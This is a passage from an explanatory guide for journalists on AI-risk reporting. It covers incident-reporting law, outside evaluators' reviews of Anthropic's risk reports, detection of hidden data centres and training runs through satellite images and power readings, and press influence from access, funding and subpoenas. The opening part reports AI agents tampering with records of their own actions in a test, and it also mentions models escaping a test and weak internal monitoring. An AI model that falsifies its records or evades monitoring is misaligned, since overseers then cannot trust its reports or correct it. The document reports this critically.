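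The Hugging Face incident may not meet the act's definition of a reportable incident. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below the billion dollars that the act sets for a catastrophe. The fourth situation in the definition comes closest, because METR and Redwood found that agents had tampered with records of their own actions in a test designed to measure hacking, not deceit. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a marking program and that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. A reporter who learns that a company filed no report should therefore ask which part of the definition applied before calling the failure to report illegal.

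The deadline runs from discovery, so the act doesn't require developers to report incidents they haven't noticed. It also doesn't require them to announce unreleased models. But large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and these summaries may be the closest thing to an official record of such models.

Journalists can't get these documents with a records request, because SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and the summaries from the California Public Records Act. The exemption is understandable, since a report may describe a security hole that is still open, and companies may write more frankly if competitors can't read them. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing what a company told the state with what it told the public. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report on the incidents,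 but only with the information anonymised and combined.

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit when it takes effect in January 2027. Journalists don't receive copies of the reports under either law.

Older laws may help reporters more. A company that loses Californians' personal data generally has to notify them. If more than 500 people are affected, it must also send the notice to the state's attorney general, who publishes it. The breached company may not know or say that an AI system was involved, but a reporter can compare the notice's dates and description with what a source inside an AI developer remembers. A reporter can also ask a developer whether it has reported a given incident and when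 it discovered it. A false denial carries some legal risk because SB 53 bans materially false statements.

### What an outside evaluator can see

Some outsiders get to read what companies withhold. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Reporters have only the public version, which omits some of the material.

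The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, though mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less trust in its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The most important difference for journalists concerns monitoring, the systems meant to catch a model misbehaving inside the company. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful reporter with only the public text would have formed too favourable an impression and had no way to tell.

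The reviewers read a report that Anthropic had written and did not search Anthropic's logs, so they could not have found an incident that its staff had overlooked. METR had also run a pilot study in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The January incident was already in Anthropic's files by then, but Anthropic didn't know about it and so could not have told METR.

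Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or cut parts of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers say its comments led to only minor changes and didn't affect their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, but the reviewers did disclose the terms. An evaluator that worked under a veto without disclosing it would be a much worse source.

Access has since improved. Anthropic provided extensive internal data and the private report for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR was free to disclose any redactions and whether they affected its findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that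 speeds up AI research. For its separate investigation of the four incidents, METR may read transcripts from outside the periods when they happened, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

Few reporters will get such terms, and an employee who gave a journalist the same information could lose their job. But reporters can work without the company's invitation, which evaluators usually need, and the *Wall Street Journal* did not need Google's permission to publish.

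Reporters who cite an outside review should find out what the evaluator was allowed to read, who chose the period the review covered, and who could stop publication. In the OpenAI investigation, the company chose the period, a week that began after the first warnings and ended before the date when OpenAI says it learned what its models had done.

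## Could a large data centre or training run be kept secret?

A company would find it very hard to hide one of today's largest data centres. Smaller sites are much easier to miss. Even a complete map of the world's data centres wouldn't show which models companies were training in them.

### Why the largest sites are hard to hide

Researchers often measure a site in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that 10,000 of these chips need about 10 MW, so 100,000 need about 100 MW. Cooling and other overheads typically add 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The total is then 130 MW, roughly what 130,000 American homes use. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 was the largest AI data centre in the world, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds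 that the record for computing power has been doubling every seven months.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why a large AI data centre is easy to spot. A rack of modern AI servers, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Fans inside the building can't remove that much heat, so the builder has to put large cooling units outdoors. Analysts look for these units and for the substation and backup generators near them. In China, builders often enclose the substation, but the cables still come out of it.

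Construction attracts attention too. About 3,000 people were working at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, and any of them could have talked to a reporter. Epoch AI thinks a project like this is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

Analysts can find a data centre from very little information. Epoch AI's staff once knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

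These successes don't show how often such searches fail, because undiscovered sites can't be counted. Chip sales offer a partial check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is enough to fill one of the largest sites in the world, so chip counts alone can't rule out a secret site of that size. Such a site is still unlikely, because its owner would also have to hide the cooling, the power supply and thousands of workers.

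### What a search can miss

Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The first version, in November 2025, had 13 American sites and covered about 15%. By September 2026 the database had 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so many of the sites it doesn't cover are probably not secret. But the interval is wide, and Epoch AI may have missed anywhere from 20% to 70% of the world's capacity.

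Small sites account for much of the uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres of all kinds exceed 10 MW (a 70% interval). The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out some Chinese facilities and some that companies run for their own use.

Data centres start to look less distinctive as their power falls to around 10 MW. Cooling towers still make a small 10 MW building stand out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Joshua Clymer's image-recognition program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, though four sites are too few to establish where recognition fails. Electricity records are also ambiguous, because a steady 10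 MW load could come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

Satellite analysts might overlook a site large enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. By Epoch AI's figures, the 25,000 older chips that probably trained GPT-4 had only about as much computing power as 7,600 H100s. Later models took far more, with xAI training Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

AI chips can also share a building with other tenants' computers. xAI had 11,000 H100s in part of a building in Atlanta, according to data published by Globaia. Pictures of the cooling equipment couldn't have shown how much of the heat came from xAI's chips. Business Insider learned of the cluster from documents held by a local development authority. Rules on publishing permits vary even more between countries than between American towns, so in many countries a reporter would have no such documents.

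Even the number of data centres is uncertain. Yglesias (2026) writes in *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers* that he abandoned a planned article because he couldn't find out how many companies had built in 2025. Charts from two research organisations differed on how far Virginia leads Texas, partly because one counted data centres and the other gigawatts. Someone who works on data-centre deals at a large technology company told him that firms treat some of the missing information as trade secrets.

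### A building, its chips and its use

A reporter who finds a site can easily claim too much about it. Beyond locating the building, the reporter needs separate evidence that it holds AI chips and that someone is using those chips to train a particular model.

| Evidence | A building exists | It holds AI chips | It is training a particular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes | Dense cooling suggests it | No |
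| Permits and utility records | Usually, though plans change | Sometimes, if they describe the equipment | No |
| Delivery and purchase records | Sometimes | Yes, if they give the address | No |
| Detailed power readings | Yes | They may suggest it | They may suggest training, but not of which model |
| Internal logs, or staff who worked on the run | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with a treaty. It treats hidden data centres and undeclared uses of known ones as separate problems. Its proposed checks rely mainly on chip monitoring, staff interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement.

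Outsiders can sometimes estimate a data centre's capacity without being able to confirm who uses it or which models are trained there. At Google's site in Omaha, they estimated one building's cooling capacity to within 1% of the figure in a permit, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* still marks Google DeepMind's use of the site as "speculative". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the computing power at a campus in Ulanqab, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, at 123,000 H100-equivalents, but describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". The campus's operator, VNET, has said, without identifying any models, that it handles training-related requests there, which suggests that customers use the site to train models.

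A data centre's user can also change without any difference visible in photographs. xAI built Colossus 1, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user.

Planned uses are even harder to confirm. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek reportedly wants them for inference, which means running finished models to answer users, and has no current plans to train models on them. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes the plan to people familiar with the matter and says DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Satellite images may eventually confirm that the data centre was built, but not whether DeepSeek uses the chips only for inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that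 even the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a requirement to check who the customers are.

### What a power meter could detect

Training leaves a trace in a site's electricity use. The chips draw high power while they process a batch of data and less while they exchange results, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference produces a more irregular load. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole facility's supply could detect the training cycle.

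Their program splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists throughout, allowing for drift because one slow or overheated chip can delay the whole run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated training runs when the frequency was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The new program caught at least 96% at every level of drift. The researchers set the threshold for each test so that 1% of five-minute periods without a large training run would trigger a false alarm.

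A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. One flagged period is therefore weak evidence. Combining the readings over a whole day produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The program also caught most, but not all, of the simulated runs whose operators were trying to hide them.

False positives could be more common at real sites. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk inference, a program unrelated to AI, or the chips' own power management can produce a similar rhythm. The researchers simulated all the facility readings and did not check their model of inference against measurements. A detection also wouldn't identify the model or the customer.

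A reporter's main obstacle is access. The method assumes that whoever is checking the site owns a tamper-evident meter on its power supply. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the program caught only 33% of runs, so ordinary utility records, which usually have a reading every 15 minutes or every hour, would be useless. In an earlier experiment on real hardware, Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, but they clamped their probe around a chip's power cables, which requires access to the server.

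This research is mainly useful to governments that might one day inspect each other's data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought power use would probably be a poor guide to what a determined government's chips were doing. They recommended tracking chips through the supply chain instead of trying to detect secret data centres, partly because one training run can increasingly be split across several sites. The 2026 results are more encouraging, but only a test at a real facility could show whether their pessimism was justified.

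### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from commercial satellite images, Huawei documents, a public disclosure about one building and estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The site was never secret, since land clearing followed an official ceremony in October 2023, but the amount of AI computing it contained was uncertain.

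The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, which Epoch AI's cooling model converts to 286 MW of IT power.

The next step was to find out which buildings were running. In some images the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records each colour at a different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also mentions water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. By August 2026 three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. A local government notice in September indicated that the fourth was complete but not yet in use.

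Because the pictures don't show the chips, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei had equipped the buildings with the chip models it was selling about four months earlier, and that about 76% of the racks were in use, the rate reported for the surrounding area. It estimated that the three running buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

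Cottier and Bye conclude that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval for Horinger's share is about 3% to 12%, so their statement that it has "less than one-tenth" of the capacity is probably right. Huawei documents describe servers designed for both training and inference, so the study doesn't establish that anyone is training a particular model there.

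Huawei does not appear to have responded publicly to the estimate. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, puts the official total for all of Inner Mongolia at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026 (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and the VNET campus alone add up to about 404,000. Both figures could be right, because Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations and the official total may count more precise ones, which chips perform more slowly. A reporter would need to find out which kind the official total counts before using either figure to check the other.

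According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC breached US export restrictions by making about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. By comparison, estimates of smuggled chips are typically in the tens of thousands. RAND links the dies to the 910B and 910C, the Huawei chips that Epoch AI thinks are at Horinger. Some of the dies may well be there, but a reporter would need purchase records, an insider or one of the chips to show it.

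### What to write when a search finds nothing

Suppose a reporter hears a rumour that a developer has a secret 200 MW site in one of three counties, and thinks it has a 20% chance of being true. If a search of recent images would find such a site nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If the rumour is about a 5 MW site, which the search would find only three times out of ten, the chance falls to about 15%. If the rumour is that the developer is training a secret model at a well-known site, the images are irrelevant and the chance stays at 20%.

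A story should therefore describe the search as well as its result. A reporter who examined the whole area and could have recognised a site of that size can fairly write "Satellite images taken up to 18 August show no unannounced data centre above 100 MW in the three counties", but the same search would not support "The company has no secret data centre". The date of the images matters because xAI reportedly built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, so images from six months ago could miss a whole project. A site's absence from Epoch AI's database is weaker evidence, since the database may leave out more than half of the world's capacity.

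If a source alleges a secret training run and the reporter has only pictures of the building, the reporter should make clear that the pictures neither support nor contradict the allegation. Internal logs or accounts from people who worked on the run could support it. Editors should also be wary of printing a photograph of a busy data centre beside the claim, because readers may take it as corroboration.

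## How do access, money and legal pressure shape the coverage?

AI companies control much of what reporters want, including interviews and early access to new models, and some of them pay the publishers that report on them. Foundations with strong views on AI pay some reporters' salaries. These ties can affect which stories newsrooms pursue, though they don't make a story wrong.

### Access

Before a launch, AI developers often brief selected reporters under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. They may also let reporters try the model early, or give one outlet an exclusive interview. An embargo can improve a story by giving the reporter days instead of an hour to read a technical report. But the company chooses who gets the material, and it can leave out a critical reporter next time. If the terms forbid showing the material to outside experts, the first stories will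 contain little independent criticism.

Companies sometimes withdraw access. Karen Hao has said that OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after her critical 2020 profile of the company. But Altman kept talking to the *New Yorker*'s reporters while they were finishing a much more damaging article. A famous magazine that will publish with or without a company's cooperation has bargaining power that few specialist reporters have.

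Content studies show that AI news follows the industry closely. In the best-known one, from 2018, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute analysed eight months of coverage in six British outlets. The institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

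More recent studies found similar patterns. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. This study and the earlier one counted different things in different countries, so they don't show that industry's share has doubled since 2018. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that much of the coverage in Brazil repeated product announcements, even more so in the specialist technology press than in general outlets.

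Reporters can quote industry sources often for reasons unrelated to access. Product launches are news, and an article that accuses a company of wrongdoing should include the company's reply. The Brazilian study attributes uncritical coverage mainly to time pressure, public-relations material and a lack of expertise. To isolate the effect of access, researchers would need to compare how briefed and unbriefed reporters covered the same launch. These studies also predate the incidents of 2026, which produced a lot of coverage that companies had not planned.

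Newsrooms can at least stop companies from controlling what they publish. The *Editorial standards and ethics* of Transformer, a newsletter about AI, forbid staff to let sources approve quotes or read drafts. The newsletter also pays for its own travel to corporate events and refuses gifts worth more than about $50. These rules don't help a reporter whom a company has stopped inviting to events. That reporter will have to rely more on insiders and public records.

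### Licensing deals and lawsuits

In a content-licensing deal, an AI developer pays a publisher to use its articles, for example to train models or to answer users' questions. Publishers have had to decide whether to make a deal or sue, the NPR reporter Bobby Allyn said in an interview published by Bennett and Hudgins (2024). News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024 that the *Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and later licensed its articles to Amazon.

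Contracts and lawsuits with AI developers could bias publishers' coverage in opposite directions. A publisher that wants its contract renewed has a reason to criticize the developer less, while one that is suing benefits if the public sees the developer as a thief.

Some evidence suggests that deals don't prevent critical stories. The *Journal* has kept publishing unflattering reports about OpenAI, including Keach Hagey's account of Altman's firing. Vox Media announced its own deal with OpenAI in the same month that its site Vox exposed the company's exit agreements. Vox now adds a note about the deal to its articles on OpenAI, and the *Times* likewise mentions its lawsuit in its coverage of the company.

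Published coverage can't show which stories an editor quietly dropped. No published study seems to test whether deals with AI companies change an outlet's coverage. A good study would count critical stories at each outlet before and after its deal, and compare the change with that at similar outlets without deals. Without this comparison, if opinion of OpenAI worsened generally, the resulting rise in critical stories could hide any effect of the money.

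OpenAI also pays for journalism programmes. In September 2026 it promised another $10 million to the Lenfest Institute, whose fellowships help local newsrooms use AI. Half of that is credit for OpenAI's products, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A small newspaper that comes to depend on those products may find it awkward to investigate OpenAI, though it probably wouldn't have done so anyway.

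### OpenAI's purchase of a talk show

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show with a small but influential audience in Silicon Valley. It was OpenAI's first purchase of a media company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. TBPN had expected about $5 million of advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple it in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). If the reported price is right, OpenAI paid at least 20 times the advertising revenue expected for 2025, so it probably wanted more than that income.

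In a message to staff published by OpenAI (2026), the executive Fidji Simo wrote that the company had a responsibility to help create a space for "a real, constructive conversation" about AI. She promised that the show TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. But she also wanted its team to help with OpenAI's communications and marketing, and the show reports to Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs. Even with full control of the programme, the hosts could find it hard to criticise a campaign they had helped to design.

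One of the hosts, John Coogan, told viewers that "we can say whatever we want because we're live". Broadcasting live stops OpenAI from cutting remarks before they air, but as the owner it can still replace the hosts later.

According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the conflict of interest is a valid concern, but people assume the worst only when the buyer is a technology company. The commentary argues that an owner with money and a commitment to quality can be good for a media business.

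It may be hard to tell whether OpenAI's purchase of TBPN changes the show. PPC Land's headline, *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions*, sums up the criticism of its earlier interviews. If that criticism is fair, the tone may stay much the same under OpenAI. It would be more useful to compare how much time TBPN gives to bad news about OpenAI with how much it gives to bad news about Anthropic or Google.

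### Who pays for AI reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022, pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Its fellows train for three months and then spend nine months at an outlet such as *Time* or CBS News. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. The 2025 class had 16 fellows. When advertising its reporting grants, the Tarbell Center estimated that only a few dozen full-time AI reporters existed. The number has probably grown since, but 16 people could still be a noticeable share of the field.

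Most of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

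Critics argue that such donors are buying coverage of their own concerns. In *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Crozier (2026) made a related complaint about funders' ties to Anthropic in the same newspaper, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

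The *Examiner*'s review is weak evidence of influence, because it didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Its list of suspect topics includes deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which reporters without such funding also cover. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, found that some of the fellows' scoops were positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

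Tarbell's rules are typical of donor-funded news. The American Press Institute advises newsrooms to keep editorial control and never let funders review a story before publication. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reports that Tarbell describes two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms it funds. Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks the newsrooms to disclose its support. Host outlets told Tani that their own editors direct the fellows.

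These firewalls cover the editing of stories, but a funder can also influence coverage by deciding which jobs exist and who gets them. In October 2025 NBC News announced large layoffs, a month after taking on a Tarbell fellow whose salary didn't come out of its budget. Tarbell says it doesn't select fellows for their ideology, but when it recruited for the 2025 class, it described its ideal applicants as concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. Even if Tarbell never contacts an editor about a story, a fellow may be more interested in safety stories than in, say, stories about AI in farming.

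The fellows may also do better work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote on Manifund that they had usually read the paper they were asking about and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so he is not neutral, but he is well placed to notice errors in articles about his own research.

### Two disputes over disclosure

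In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal demands to non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter, not about the facts. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, is also a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

The institute's $150,000 is less than 1% of the money in Manifund's list, so it is hard to believe it bought the story. But NBC should have disclosed the link from the start, which would have given readers less reason for suspicion. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Tani thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters from an outside organisation with an ideological point of view. His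 own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

The second dispute involves a financial interest as well as an opinion. On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic set the price of its shares, the *New York Times* published an article by its new writer on AI, Jasmine Sun, about what Anthropic's employees believe. Earlier that year she had received $50,000 from a residency programme run by Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. Omidyar had bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares in 2024, which were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The article didn't mention the payment, according to 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a Chinese news report that relies on the American site ZeroHedge.

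Omidyar said its residents have full editorial autonomy, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the article. Sun had also received Tarbell money, but Crosson said it paid for a different article, about data centres, which disclosed the grant. A rule that covers only an article's own funding would therefore not have required disclosure in the *Times*. A better rule would cover any recent payment to the author from an organisation with a stake in the subject.

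### Larger grants, and a funder with different views

Tarbell is about to have more influence. In October 2026 it promised to spend $10 million on newsrooms and large reporting projects by the end of 2027, after committing about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first two awards both benefit NPR, with $480,000 for a video podcast called *Machine Gods* and $250,000 for a desk that covers power and influence. Losing a grant of that size would probably hurt a newsroom more than losing one fellow, so the new fund could make editors more reluctant to offend Tarbell even if it never asks them for anything.

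The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* criticises technology companies for "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and for gaining influence over the media through grants. The Center's nine new fellows will investigate infrastructure, surveillance and governments' use of AI in countries including Jordan, Malawi and Indonesia. A funder that regards talk of extinction as a company narrative could bias coverage as much as one that takes the danger seriously. Having both kinds of funder probably gives readers a wider range of stories, but few American or European foundations seem eager to pay for reporting on the benefits of AI.

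### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

The legal demands in the NBC story were subpoenas, orders to produce documents or testimony for a court case. At least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received them in 2025 as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. Several of the non-profits called the subpoenas intimidation, according to the NBC report reproduced in San Francisco Foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The foundation also received a subpoena.

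*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received two subpoenas from OpenAI, one for the group and one for himself. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy knocked as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode had worked on. Mowshowitz reproduces his account in *OpenAI #15*.

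OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that delivery by a sheriff was standard, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only commented on how it fitted with other standards. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, so questions about its funding were reasonable. It is harder to see why a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure required messages about a state bill.

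For journalists, the most worrying subpoena went to the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Reporter's privilege generally doesn't protect a source who receives the subpoena directly, so a reporter's messages to an advocacy group could end up with a company's lawyers even if neither the reporter nor the group is a party to the case.

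The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, denied ever speaking to Musk or taking his money. He also said that insurers had turned the group down because of news coverage of the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. If so, the subpoena and the reporting on it harmed the group in a way that OpenAI may not have intended.

### Lawsuits and the laws against abusive ones

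A company can also sue a critic directly, and the cost of a defence can harm the critic even if the claim fails. X, the social network that later merged with xAI, sued the watchdog group Media Matters in 2023 over a report that X had shown companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X accused the group of manipulating the feed to produce those pairings. Media Matters laid off about a dozen people the following year and partly blamed its legal battles.

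Lawyers call a suit meant to silence someone a SLAPP, a strategic lawsuit against public participation. California's anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant ask a judge early on to dismiss a claim over speech on a public issue. If the claimant can't show that the claim has some merit, the judge dismisses it and the claimant normally pays the defendant's legal fees. Most states have similar laws of varying strength. There is no federal one, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the state laws. X sued in a federal court in Texas, where federal judges don't apply the state's anti-SLAPP law. A 2024 European Union directive provides for early dismissal of clearly unfounded claims, but only in cross-border cases.

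These laws mostly don't help with subpoenas, because a subpoena is not a lawsuit against the person who receives it. The recipient can ask the court to cancel or narrow it, usually at their own expense. A threatening letter costs the company even less than a subpoena. Nobody can count the stories that editors abandoned after receiving one, so the record of lawsuits probably understates the pressure, especially on freelancers without a newsroom's lawyers or insurance.

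### Time and expertise

An article about an AI company may be uncritical because the reporter was rushed. A developer can publish a hundred-page technical report on the morning of a launch, leaving the reporter a few hours to summarise its claims and call an expert who hasn't had time to read it either. Checking whether a new model is safer than the last one could require thousands of tests, and the reporter may not have access to the older model.

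Tarbell argues in its funding appeal on Manifund that editors with fewer staff have to concentrate on the day's news, and that even a good technology desk tends to prioritize model releases and funding deals over slower trends. Tarbell benefits if donors believe this, but the Brazilian researchers reached a similar conclusion.

Long investigations are expensive. Farrow and Marantz worked on their Altman article for a year and a half. Employing two full-time reporters for that long would cost $225,000 to $360,000 at the salaries Tarbell pays its ordinary fellows, not counting editors, fact-checkers, lawyers or travel. Tarbell's earlier grants were at most $20,000, which would pay its lowest-paid fellow for about three months. A Pulitzer Center fellowship is worth at most $25,000 over ten months, so a fellow in an expensive city would need another income.

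Newsrooms can share the cost of an investigation by working together. The Latin American Center for Investigative Journalism (El CLIP) investigated technology companies' lobbying with the Brazilian outlet Agência Pública and 15 other media partners, according to GIJN. Reporters can also ask the public for data. Bloomberg collected records from Uber and Lyft drivers in New York to show how the apps locked drivers out and restricted their pay, without seeing any of the companies' code. Asking the public works best when many people each have a small piece of the evidence. If only a few engineers have seen a test result, a newsroom still has to pay a reporter to spend months gaining the trust of one of them, with no guarantee of a story.

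## Why do some AI-risk stories reach a wide public and others not?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The 27-year-old had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superhuman AI that improves itself. Five days later the announcement had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post.

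People more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings since 2023, but none of those warnings got as much traction as Coxon's. Traction means how far a story spreads beyond its first readers to other outlets, the general public and legislators, and how much it influences company decisions. It depends only partly on evidence. Coxon published no documents, while some carefully documented investigations of AI systems have had few readers outside the field.

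### Five warnings compared

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's resignation with earlier warnings from inside the industry. The table uses Lichtenberg's account and takes the later count of Coxon's views from *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

| Warning | Main message | Views on X | Circumstances |
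|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | Human-level AI may be much closer than he had thought, with a 10–20% chance of catastrophe | No comparable figure | ChatGPT was about five months old |
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | Altman's firing and return still dominated news about OpenAI |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours | Public opinion was turning against data centres |
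| More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign an open letter, July 2026 | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development | No comparable figure | OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test |
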